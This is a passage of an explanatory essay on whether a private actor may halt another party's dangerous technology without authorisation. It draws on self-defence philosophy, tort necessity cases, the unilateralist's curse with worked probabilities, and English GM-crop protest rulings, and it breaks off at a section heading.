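# When a private actor may halt another's dangerous technology on its own authority

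## The question and the tests used to answer it

A private actor is a firm, group or individual that holds no public office and acts without state orders. Public bodies usually deal with dangerous technology. Governments license, inspect and ban hazardous products, and courts can order a firm to stop selling one. In a unilateral halt, a private actor concludes that another party's technology is about to hurt people and stops that party's activity without the consent of that party (the target) or authorisation from a court or government. Campaigners have done this to genetically modified crops, security researchers to networks of hijacked computers, and in July 2026 one company did it to another company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Whether anyone may do this is partly a moral question, and much of the writing on it is by philosophers of self-defence.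 It is also partly a legal question, which judges have faced in disputes over damaged docks and burning houses.

In a hypothetical case, two firms, Alder and Birch, sell software that controls chemical dosing in municipal water plants. Birch will release a new version on Friday. Alder's engineers have studied a test copy and believe that under rare conditions the new version would overdose the water supply, killing about 10,000 people in the cities that install it. Birch's engineers have heard the objection but sincerely believe the product is safe. The regulator usually takes weeks to answer a complaint.

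### The range of responses

Alder has several options before Friday, which differ in how far they intrude on Birch. It can warn Birch, the regulator, the water companies or the newspapers. If Birch depends on a component that Alder makes, Alder can refuse to supply it. It can sue and ask a judge to delay the release. It can protect its own systems by keeping Birch's software off them. More intrusively, it can interfere with Birch's property, for instance by disabling the servers that distribute Birch's software. The most intrusive option is to use force against Birch's staff or premises.

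Warning and suing leave the decision to somebody else. A successful lawsuit does end in a halt, but a court has authorised it. Refusing to supply is harder to classify, because Alder withholds only what is its own, yet Birch may be just as stuck as if its servers had been shut down. The list is ordered by intrusiveness, which can differ from harm. A supplier who withdraws a part that water plants can't replace may kill more people than an intruder who takes a server down for an hour. Still, the order has some moral basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) lists several distinctions that many philosophers accept, including that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

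### Whether a sincere developer is liable

Interfering with Birch's property would ordinarily wrong Birch, but there are two main ways to explain why it might be permissible. On a lesser-evil justification, the person harmed keeps the right against the harm, and others may override that right only to prevent something much worse. On a widespread view, the victim then has a claim to compensation. The standard example is an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. On a liability justification, the person harmed has lost the usual claim against harm that stops a threat, because they are responsible for that threat. A would-be murderer can't complain when the intended victim fights back, can't ask for compensation, and may not hit back.

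If Birch is liable, Alder may impose heavy losses on it to save a few lives. Otherwise, stopping Birch must do much more good than harm, and Alder probably owes Birch money afterwards.

Philosophers have tested their accounts of liability on a small stock of cases, mostly about killing, though they expect much of the reasoning to apply to lesser harms. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, describes a driver who maintains his car well and drives carefully but loses control of it through freak bad luck. The car will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up with him inside. On the culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, the driver is not liable because he has done nothing blameworthy. Birch would not be liable either if it had tested its software properly. Judith Jarvis Thomson looks only at causes and reaches the opposite verdict. She holds that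 anyone who is about to kill a person without a right to do so has no right against being killed in defense, even someone the wind has blown down a well onto the victim. By the same reasoning, if Birch's software is going to poison people, Birch is liable however sincere it is. Critics reply that, on Thomson's account, a falling stone would violate rights.

McMahan takes a middle position. The driver is liable because he chose to drive for his own ends, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. McMahan contrasts him with a man who will cause a death by pressing a button on his phone, which a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. That man isn't liable, because phoning isn't a risky kind of activity and he could not have foreseen the result. Releasing dosing software to dozens of cities seems much more like driving than phoning, since any competent developer knows that such products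 sometimes fail, and Alder has told Birch how this one might. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for people with good grounds for a mistaken belief that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. The term closely fits a sincere Birch.

McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree, so on his account a sincere developer can be liable, but to less harm than a reckless one. If the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver and accepting a modest injury to herself, she might have to share the harm in that way. He admits that ambulance drivers are a problem for his account. They impose the same risk for a far better reason, and it seems wrong to call them liable, but he finds no principled point between driving an ambulance and driving to the shops at which liability begins. A firm that makes drinking water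 safer will naturally compare itself to the ambulance driver. Jonathan Quong's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside the others, offers such a firm another defence. He argues that careful driving benefits everyone so much that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, so the unlucky driver isn't liable. A developer who followed accepted testing practice could make a similar argument. David Clark objects that Quong's account leaves out mistakes about whether one's act endangers anyone at all, which is the mistake Birch would be making.

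All of this assumes that the software will kill. If the chance is a few per cent, it probably won't. In another of McMahan's cases, a stranded motorist knocks at a door, and the frightened householder mistakes him for the motorist's identical twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. Defenders of the responsibility account hold that the householder is liable even though his belief is reasonable, and that the motorist may fight back because the motorist threatened nobody. Alder runs a serious risk of making the same mistake. If Birch's product turned out to be safe, a halt would be an attack on a firm that posed no threat, and Alder would be the liable party.

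If the danger is real and the developer could have foreseen it, sincerity probably reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what the developer must put up with. If the danger is only possible, liability is a weak basis for a halt, and Alder would do better to argue from lesser evil and accept the stricter terms.

### Proportionality and necessity, with numbers

A halt is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm one can expect it to prevent. McMahan splits this test according to who suffers the harm. Narrow proportionality applies to people who are liable to some harm, and limits how much. Wide proportionality applies to people who aren't liable to any, and requires the good to considerably exceed the harm. If Birch is liable, its lost sales fall under the narrow test. Any harm to households that drink water from plants running Birch's current software falls under the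 wide test, whether or not Birch is liable.

Suppose that Alder's engineers put the chance of disaster at 2%. With 10,000 lives at stake, that comes to 200 expected deaths. Disabling Birch's servers would have a 50% chance of stopping the release. It would also cut off plants that rely on the present version, and Alder expects 20 people to die as a result. An urgent appeal to the regulator would have a 40% chance of stopping the release and would cause no deaths.

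| Option | Expected deaths averted (2% danger) | Deaths caused | Net saving (2% danger) | Net saving (1% danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alert the regulator | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Unilateral halt | 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 |

Compared with doing nothing, the halt saves five people for each one it kills. That is the same ratio as in the trolley case, and many people would call it proportionate. But the halt fails the necessity test, which requires that no less harmful means would avert the danger about as well.

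The words "about as well" are hard to make precise, as Lazar (2012) shows in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. Suppose a defender could disarm an attacker with a 0.5 chance of success or shoot her dead with a 0.9 chance. A rule that always demands the gentler option gives no weight to the defender's life. A rule that always allows the surer option would permit killing the attacker, where breaking a rib might do, just to raise the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar concludes that no threshold works and that one has to compare the options in pairs, asking whether the extra harm in one is worth the extra protection it brings. In his example, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second fails because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more.

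Do the same for Alder. Compared with the appeal to the regulator, the halt averts 20 more deaths and causes 20 more. On a bare count that is a dead heat. But Lazar's measure is morally weighted harm, in which an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to someone responsible for the threat, and the 20 who die when the plants lose their software are bystanders. Killing 20 bystanders to save 20 other people is not something a lesser-evil justification can support. The halt therefore passes proportionality, at least arguably, and fails necessity. (The reverse can't happen so long as doing no harm is an option, since one of the pairs to compare is always the halt and doing nothing.)

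If the estimated danger is halved to 1%, the halt is clearly worse, saving a net 30 lives where the regulator saves 40. If it is doubled to 4%, the halt does better, saving a net 180 against 160, but it kills 20 bystanders to save 40 more people than the regulator would. No one has settled what ratio of people saved to people killed a lesser-evil justification needs. If the trolley problem's five to one is taken as a rough mark, Alder would have to put the danger at 10% for the halt to reach it. The choice therefore depends on a few percentage points in an estimate that Alder made by itself about a competitor. Where several firms hold such estimates, the most alarmed will be the one to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

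The regulator's powers bear on Alder's choice between halting and alerting, even though they aren't Alder's powers, because Alder can send the alert itself. Whether other people's options count matters more when the regulator already has the case, or when the water companies could simply decline the update. *Necessity and Other-Defence* addresses the general question with a variation on the careful driver. The pedestrian can still save herself only by killing him, but now a rescuer can, and will, burst his tyres with a spike strip and merely injure him. If each person's options are considered separately, both acts count as necessary. The paper argues for pooling the options, because defensive harm exists to avert the threat and not to punish, so it shouldn't matter who has the gentler means. It concedes, however, that a victim who cannot know that the rescuer will step in may reasonably act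 alone. A 40% chance falls far short of knowing that the rescuer will come, and this is perhaps the best defence available to a private actor in Alder's position.

Alder can also alert the regulator first and halt the release only if the regulator fails to. This raises the expected net saving to 128, which is the regulator's 80 plus another 80 in the 60% of cases where Alder's halt is still needed. By then the alternative to the halt is inaction, so the necessity objection is much weaker. But a regulator's refusal means something different from its silence, because an official who examined the software and found nothing wrong has given Alder a reason to lower its 2% estimate, while one who never opened the letter has not.

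Whether there is time for this sequence depends on whether the danger is imminent, meaning so close that waiting for the authorities would take too long. The Chatham House Principles on the use of force by states, quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, treat imminence as an aspect of necessity, meaning that no time remains for non-forcible measures with a reasonable chance of working. On this reading, Friday matters only because it leaves fewer alternatives.

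A private actor can also shorten that list by delaying. Philosophers discuss a victim who destroys his Taser and then has only a gun. Jonas Haeg argues that such earlier choices don't count against someone defending himself from a blameworthy attacker, but make the defence harder to justify when the attacker is not to blame. If Alder found the flaw in March and kept quiet until Thursday night, it would have a weak case for pleading that time had run out, and Birch's sincerity would make that case weaker.

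McMahan builds necessity into liability, so on his view Birch would not be liable to the harm of an unnecessary halt, and Alder would wrong Birch by imposing one. Helen Frowe has set out an alternative on which defensive force must be a means of averting the threat but need not be the least harmful one. On that view, a gunman remains liable to proportionate force even if his victim could have escaped by parachute. Shooting him would still be wrong, but he would have no complaint. Similarly, Alder would act wrongly by imposing an unnecessary halt, but Birch would have no grievance, which is hard to accept when a developer has acted in good faith.

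Alder must make all these judgements on the evidence it has. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots an attacker because he doesn't know about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them. Lazar argues that the shooting meets the necessity test because the standard is what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge. Otherwise almost no defensive killing would pass, since some gentler method nearly always existed. As Steinhoff describes her view in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, Frowe goes further by separating permissibility, which depends on the defender's perspective, from liability, which depends on the facts. Alder might then act permissibly against Birch even if Birch was never liable. Steinhoff rejects the account, partly because he thinks objective standards of permissibility can guide action well enough.

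None of these writers gives a figure for how likely a danger must be. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, complained that almost none of a large literature dealt with the probability of the feared act, even though self-defence always comes before that act. That literature has grown since, but most of the debate still concerns cases in which the facts are given, which is a serious gap when a danger has a 2% chance of occurring.

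### Private and public necessity in tort law

Judges have had to settle similar questions with real ropes and gunpowder. Tort law governs claims by one party against another for harm done, and necessity can there excuse what would otherwise be a trespass. (Criminal courts hear a related plea, the necessity defence, from people who say that they broke the law to avert a greater harm.)

Private necessity covers people who damage another's property to save their own. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave, and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope as it wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship but made the shipowner pay because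 they had deliberately preserved the ship at the dock's expense. It drew a comparison to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented, reasoning that if the master was not at fault, the damage was an accident, and that a person who builds a dock and contracts with ships takes that risk. A dock owner also may not simply push a ship off. The majority cited a Vermont case in which a dock owner had to pay because his representative had unmoored a vessel sheltering from a storm.

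The rule, roughly, is that the actor may act but must pay for the damage. It fits Alder's case only in part. The court expressly set aside cases where the plaintiff's own property is the threat, and on Alder's theory Birch's software is the threat. So Vincent doesn't establish that Alder would owe Birch anything. The water users harmed by the halt are much more like the dock owner, because nothing they owned threatened anyone.

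Public necessity covers destruction that protects a community. During the San Francisco fire of 24 December 1849, John Geary, the city's alcalde (chief magistrate), blew up a house and store to stop the flames while the owners were still carrying out their goods. The fire reached the site within minutes, so the house would have been lost anyway. The owners sued for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial. The California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), holding that a person who destroys a house in good faith and under apparent necessity, to save the buildings around it, is not personally liable to the owner.

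Owners in this position could not recover from the city either. *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (California Supreme Court, 1850) concerned another building that the alcalde ordered destroyed in the same fire. The city owed nothing, even though referees had found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building. The court applied the same principle in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851), after a mayor had a building pulled down. The Minnesota judges later assumed that compensation must be paid when public necessity requires taking private property. In *Surocco*, Murray had held that making a firebreak was not a taking for public use in the constitutional sense, and whether an owner was compensated could depend on that classification.

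Counsel for the Surocco owners asked who was to judge the necessity. Murray answered that the person on the spot must rely on his own judgement, but that in every case "the necessity must be clearly shown", and that anyone who tears down a building without apparent or actual necessity is liable for trespass. He conceded that irresponsible people would sometimes destroy property needlessly, and hoped the legislature would set a procedure and a way of paying the owners. The decision is of limited help to Alder, because everyone in San Francisco could see the fire, while Alder has only an estimate that Birch's release has a 2 in 100 chance of harming anyone.

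### Being right and having authority

Geary had argued both that his office gave him authority to destroy the house and that the fire made it necessary. Murray decided the case on necessity, under a rule that would also have protected a private citizen. The two defences are logically separate, and a halt can have one kind of support without the other. Justification depends on whether the halt was the right thing to do in the circumstances, and the moral tests bear on that. Legitimacy is the right to decide and to enforce the decision.

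Suppose that Alder is correct about the flaw and that the regulator, after a proper hearing, wrongly clears the release. The decision was still the regulator's to make, because a legislature gave it that job and can take the job away. Nobody gave the job to Alder, though John Locke and Robert Nozick both thought that individuals hold some right of enforcement before any state exists. Murray worried that self-interest would cloud the judgement of an owner whose house stood in the way of a fire. In this case the party that would intervene also has an interest, because Alder sells a competing product and profits from every week that Birch is off the market.

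The cities might not want the rescue. Several philosophers hold that one may defend others only if they have not validly refused, and on Jonathan Parry's version, the lives of those who refuse do not count when judging whether the defence is proportionate. Suppose the people who make up half of the 200 expected deaths had heard Alder's warning and chosen the new software anyway. Only 100 expected deaths would then count, and the halt would do worse than relying on the regulator. This leaves open whether a city council can refuse on behalf of everyone who drinks the water.

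Accountability means having to answer afterwards to someone who can demand reasons, impose penalties or order compensation. The shipowner and Geary both had to explain themselves to judges, and a firm that disabled a rival's servers under its own name could expect the same. A firm that did it anonymously would escape accountability, however good its reasons. Paying compensation doesn't confer legitimacy in retrospect. The owner of the Reynolds paid $500 and acquired no say in the running of the dock. Public authority doesn't guarantee compensation either. The men who ordered the San Francisco buildings destroyed held public office, but the city did not have to pay the owners.

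## Why well-meaning actors intervene too often

Alder estimates that Birch's software has a 2% chance of causing disaster. If Alder is the only firm that could halt the release, its estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If five firms could halt it, the most alarmed of them decides, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates the prize wins it and so tends to overpay. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

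### How the errors add up

An action's true value to everyone it affects is V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of n actors estimates V, and its estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every actor cares only about the common good and acts if its estimate is positive.

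When V is negative, an actor rightly holds back as long as its error is smaller than −V. The probability of this is Φ(−V/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. All n actors hold back with probability Φ(−V/σ)^n, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − Φ(−V/σ)^n

If the true value of intervening is V = −1 and the actors' estimates of it have a standard error of σ = 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to 29% with two actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is greedy or biased, and nobody's judgement gets worse as the group grows. The group errs more often because the decision depends on its most optimistic member, whereas an average of the estimates would become more accurate as the group grew.

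Even when every member of a group has good judgement, it can still be likely that at least one will make a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten advocacy organisations that each judge tricky cases correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them gets a given case wrong. The curse has little effect when an action is obviously terrible, but it matters more in close calls and when dangers are hard to estimate. In a model with five actors, each estimates an action's value with a normally distributed error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action's true value is −3 and the standard deviation of the errors is 1, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is less than 1%. If the true value is −1, the chance is 58%, and it rises to 84% when the standard deviation doubles to 2.

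### When any one firm can block

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If a single refusal can stop a project, the most pessimistic member of the group decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused and he stayed there.

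Suppose that Birch's new version is an improvement, with V = +1, and that any one of five rival firms could disable the servers that distribute it. Each rival has a 16% chance of concluding that the software does more harm than good. The chance that at least one of them does so, and blocks a useful product to protect the public, is again 58%. Armstrong (2016) concludes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that when many actors could each block a project, each should raise its estimate of the project's benefit.

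How much to raise the threshold for blocking depends on the number of potential blockers. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best cut-offs when both the true values of projects and the errors in estimating them follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four, the cut-off is 1. For blockers, the cut-offs are −0.54 and −1. If four firms block whenever their estimate is negative, they stop a project worth +1 about half the time. If they block only when their estimate is below −1, they stop it 9% of the time and still stop a project worth −1 94% of the time.

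If Alder took a more favorable view of Birch's product, it would lower its estimate of the danger to below 2%, where a halt does worse than an appeal to the regulator.

### When any one developer can release

The curse also affects developers. In January 2018, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published how they had synthesised horsepox, a virus that doesn't infect humans but is related to smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the publication made it technically easier to recreate smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse, since it takes only one scientist in a hundred to pursue research that the others would leave alone. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, set aside whether this experiment was justified and blamed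 a research system that leaves society more and more exposed to "unilateral actions by a few."

In the model, giving other firms a veto overcorrects for the danger that any developer can release a harmful product. Suppose that any one of five developers can release a product and that any one of five other firms can halt it, at no cost and with no risk of failure. Without these blockers, somebody releases a harmful product (V = −1) 58% of the time. With them, a harmful product almost never survives, because all five blockers would have to misjudge it. But a beneficial product (V = +1), which some developer nearly always releases, survives only 42% of the time, because the blockers move last and one mistaken blocker is enough to halt it.

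That might be worth accepting if the products are viruses, but not if they are dosing programs. Real halts also sometimes fail and cause harm themselves. Nobody can take back a published paper, and Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder when others can undo the action, though they warn that this can produce a damaging tug-of-war. Interrupting Birch's servers for an hour is a smaller mistake than destroying them, but it may not be if five rivals interrupt them in turn.

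The developers' curse should also change what a blocker infers from a product's release. Suppose half of all proposed products are worth +1 and half are worth −1. If only one developer could have released a given product, its release is fairly good evidence in its favour, and the chance that it's harmful is 16%. If any of five developers could have released it, the chance is 37%. Now suppose a firm examines a product from the five-developer case and judges it harmful. If nobody else could have halted the product, the firm should put the chance of harm at 75%. But if four other firms also examined it and would have halted it if they had judged it harmful, their inaction brings the chance below 1%.

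So Alder needs to know why the other firms did nothing. It can't learn anything from the silence of firms that never tested Birch's software, or of firms that share Alder's fears but won't break into somebody else's servers. It would learn far more by asking them.

### What correlated errors change

The calculations so far treat errors as independent, but firms in one industry read the same research and may rely on the same toxicity data. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real actors will often have overlapping information and that modelling this would be far more complicated.

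In a simple version of the model, five firms that all make exactly the same error are no more dangerous than one, and the chance of wrongful action when V = −1 is 16%, compared with 58% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.5, the chance is 41%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make the most obvious remedy, a majority vote, less effective. A majority vote among five firms goes wrong 3% of the time if their errors are independent, 11% at a correlation of 0.5, and 16% if their errors are identical, the same as for a single firm. If five firms tell the regulator that Birch's software is dangerous, the regulator should ask whether they ran separate tests or all relied on the same one.

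### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who could each undertake or spoil something for the common good. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so alone, enough that the group no longer acts (or blocks) too often. The paper describes three ways to comply.

People can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope of resolving their disagreement. Alder could send its test results to the other firms before Friday. But sharing takes time, and the people involved may not know who the others are. The information may itself be dangerous, as it was with horsepox. And people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree.

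Alternatively, each person can correct their own estimate without talking to anybody, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else in a position to act had decided against it. That is the only case in which their own choice makes a difference. This reasoning gives the cut-offs of 0.54 and 1 in a simple case. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, because they rarely know how many others could act and can't easily put a value on the outcome.

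The remaining approach asks people to defer in what they do, without changing what they believe. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person removes the bias, even one that picks the tallest. More sensibly, people can defer to existing laws and institutions where those would prevent the problem, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they can't communicate, each can act only if they think such a vote would favour acting. Bostrom and colleagues give the precedent of a halt in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed by consensus to suspend their own research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

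With five actors, independent errors and σ = 1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial action (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| Anyone may veto | under 1% | 42% |
| One person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone pools their estimates | 1% | 99% |

The value of a vote depends on who votes, and Bostrom and colleagues see reasons both to widen and to narrow the electorate. Two of three capable actors might favour something that almost all of the millions affected oppose. People who thought an action was wrong may also never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those who have the means is biased towards action. On the other side, Bostrom and colleagues consider excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. These problems are serious for halts, because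 the firms best able to disable Birch's servers are probably its competitors. A vote among them would filter out their random errors but not their common interest in getting rid of Birch.

Deferring to the regulator avoids this, and an endnote in the earlier version of the paper suggests why it might be more than a convenience. There, Bostrom and colleagues compare their principle to Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that the normal way to show that somebody has authority over you is to show that you'd act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. On that account, Alder has a reason to leave the decision to the regulator even if the regulator's engineers are no better than its own, because one decision-maker errs less often than five who can each act alone. The reason is weaker if Alder is the only firm that could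 act, or if the regulator is biased. It also doesn't hold across borders, because if every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for everyone.

Armstrong thinks existing institutions already handle most cases. For example, a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects should pass the drug on, because many later stages of development are devoted to finding side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. By the same reasoning, someone considering blocking a technology should usually leave the decision to later checks where those work. Where there are no such checks, intervention is needed more, but data is also scarce, so estimates depend heavily on each actor's model and differ widely,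 which makes the curse worse.

### Whether people already correct for it

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave in these situations through eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. In each, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

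Baldava's 2025 simulation *Unilateralist* reconstructs one of the games. A group faces two boxes, one of which contains a reward. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each member privately receives a tip that points to one of the boxes, with a known reliability between 51% and 100%. Each member must decide how reliable a tip for box B has to be to be worth acting on.

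Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked desirable. The tendency to over-impose was usually stronger, though fear of responsibility reduced it when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

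According to formulas that Baldava fitted to the results, players in a group of three required a tip to be about 76% reliable when the prize was one cent and about 80% when it was a dollar. The best threshold for three people is about 75%, so on these figures small groups were careful enough. But the best threshold rises to about 83% for five people and 97% for fifty, while the players' threshold barely changes. These figures are one modeller's approximations, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact values.

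If the finding carries over to halts, a firm may be less prone to the curse than the basic model predicts when it acts under its own name and few others could do the same, because it knows people will blame it. The prospect of blame would not restrain an anonymous intruder.

A separate objection is that the model's actors are irrational. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* illustrates this with scientists who could each publish a dangerous paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others would publish whenever they had a favourable impression, their silence means that they all have unfavourable ones, so she should distrust her own favourable impression. Rational people therefore wouldn't all follow their first impressions. But if everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet, she can't infer anything from the others' silence and is back to trusting herself.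 One stable solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to decide at random, publishing with a certain probability.

In the post's example, 15 scientists have impressions that are right 75% of the time. If they act on first impressions, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. In the stable solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%, so a harmful paper comes out 43% of the time and a beneficial one goes unpublished 18% of the time. If the two kinds of paper are equally common, the group makes the wrong decision in about 30% of cases. A single scientist deciding for everybody would be wrong in only 25% of cases, and a majority vote would be wrong in less than 2%. Rationality makes the curse much less severe, but even perfectly rational people do better to coordinate, as the post argues.

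Some evidence suggests that people can reason this way. The post cites research on federal auctions, in which firms coped well with the winner's curse, and a jury experiment in which people responded to the fact that their vote mattered only in certain situations. But a company that bids in auctions gets a lot of practice and loses its own money when it overpays. A firm deciding whether to halt a rival's product may face the choice only once, and other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. The results of Lewis and colleagues, whose participants included judges and policymakers, give little reason to expect that the firm would correct its estimate enough.

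### Whether history favours the unilateralists

Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, which is awkward for their argument. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

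"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that unilateral action has often turned out well. People may remember the successes better than the failures. The principle of conformity might also have permitted Ellsberg's leak if the imaginary electorate included the American public. The past may simply have been lucky, and a long run of luck is less surprising if the mavericks were all in effect making the same bet, on the benefits of science. Or other forces, such as excessive respect for authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse moved unilateral action closer to the right level. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting timidity that persists, removing the curse could make things worse.

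Something like the last explanation could apply to halts. A company that disables a rival's servers risks prosecution and ruinous damages. These risks deter many halts, including some good ones. The model shows that firms acting on their own estimates would halt too often, but it doesn't establish that there are too many halts when the law already forbids most of them.

Even so, these examples give little support to an actor who wants to halt another's technology. Ellsberg and Galileo released information that others wanted to suppress. In Galileo's case, the Church was the one trying to halt someone else's work.

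## Citizens who pleaded necessity: crops, bombers and AI offices

Since the 1990s, people who damaged or blocked a technology they thought dangerous have repeatedly pleaded necessity, admitting the act but claiming that it averted a greater harm. Most of these defendants were campaigners with nothing to sell, so they did not have Alder's conflict of interest. They still usually lost when a judge ruled on the law, though juries sometimes acquitted them.

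English law has several versions of the plea, including a narrow common-law defence of necessity. Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. Under section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person who damages property has a lawful excuse if they believed that other property needed immediate protection and that their methods were reasonable. Depending on the defence, a court may have to decide whether there was an emergency, whether the target was committing a crime, or what the defendant honestly believed, so the same act can pass one test and fail another.

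### Crops that the government had licensed

The leading English ruling on crops came in a civil case. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) plants founded GenetiX Snowball in about June 1998, according to Estates Gazette's *Monsanto plc v Tilly and others*. The biotechnology company Monsanto had a licence from the Department of the Environment to trial such plants. In July, campaigners uprooted its GM oilseed rape in Oxfordshire, and Monsanto asked for a permanent injunction against six of them. Mr Justice Klevan refused in April 1999 because the six might have a defence, and granted only a temporary injunction until a full hearing, according to *Monsanto loses GM court case* (1999) by the farming news service FWi.

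The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 25 November 1999 in *Monsanto Plc v Tilly & Ors* (1999). Monsanto had applied for summary judgment, which a court grants only when the other side has no arguable defence. The judges therefore had to decide only whether the campaigners' fears, if proved in court, could excuse the trespass, not whether GM oilseed rape was dangerous. They held that the fears could not excuse it. A private citizen may trespass to protect other people only in an emergency, when the danger to life or property is immediate and a reasonable person would see no alternative. The campaigners had an alternative, because a government department was responsible for deciding which crop trials were safe, and they could lobby it or challenge its decisions in court.

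The judges also thought that the real purpose of the uprooting was publicity, and that people who break the law to publicise a cause must bear the consequences, however sincere they are. Protesters who want to change the public's mind have reason to pull up a few plants in front of a camera, which does less harm than secretly clearing the whole field at night and leaves them accountable. But the secret raid fits a plea of emergency much better, because someone who thinks a field is about to contaminate its neighbours has reason to clear all of it.

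The resulting order also banned the group, on pain of jail, from encouraging others to destroy GM crops (FWi, *GM protesters face jail under ruling*, 1999). The protesters planned to petition the House of Lords, saying they had lost their right to a fair trial. Their complaint had some merit because nobody had heard their evidence about the crop, although on the court's view of the law that evidence could not have helped them.

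Four years later the High Court refused a similar plea for a different reason. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bayer, Hart, Snook, and Whistance* (2003), protesters had attached themselves to tractors sowing GM maize. Prosecutors charged them with aggravated trespass, which means trespassing to disrupt or obstruct a lawful activity. The district judge dismissed the charges because the protesters genuinely feared for the surrounding land. The Law Gazette's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bayer and Others* reports that the High Court held on appeal that this belief was no defence. A person may use reasonable force to defend property against actual or imminent damage only if causing that damage would be unlawful or criminal, and sowing the maize was lawful.

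Under this rule, the government's decision about the technology largely settles the case. If the law permits the technology, a person who blocks it can't claim to be resisting a wrong. If the law forbids it, the person can usually call the police instead.

Campaigners did win one appeal, for a reason unrelated to danger. Rowan Tilly was convicted of aggravated trespass after starting to uproot a crop of GM rape in Cambridgeshire in August 1999. Mrs Justice Rafferty overturned the conviction in October 2001, and FWi's *Court ruling favours GM protestors* (2001) described the decision as having wide implications for farmers. But the offence requires the trespasser to disrupt people who are doing something lawful, and Tilly won only because nobody had been working in the field.

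### The acquittals over the maize at Lyng

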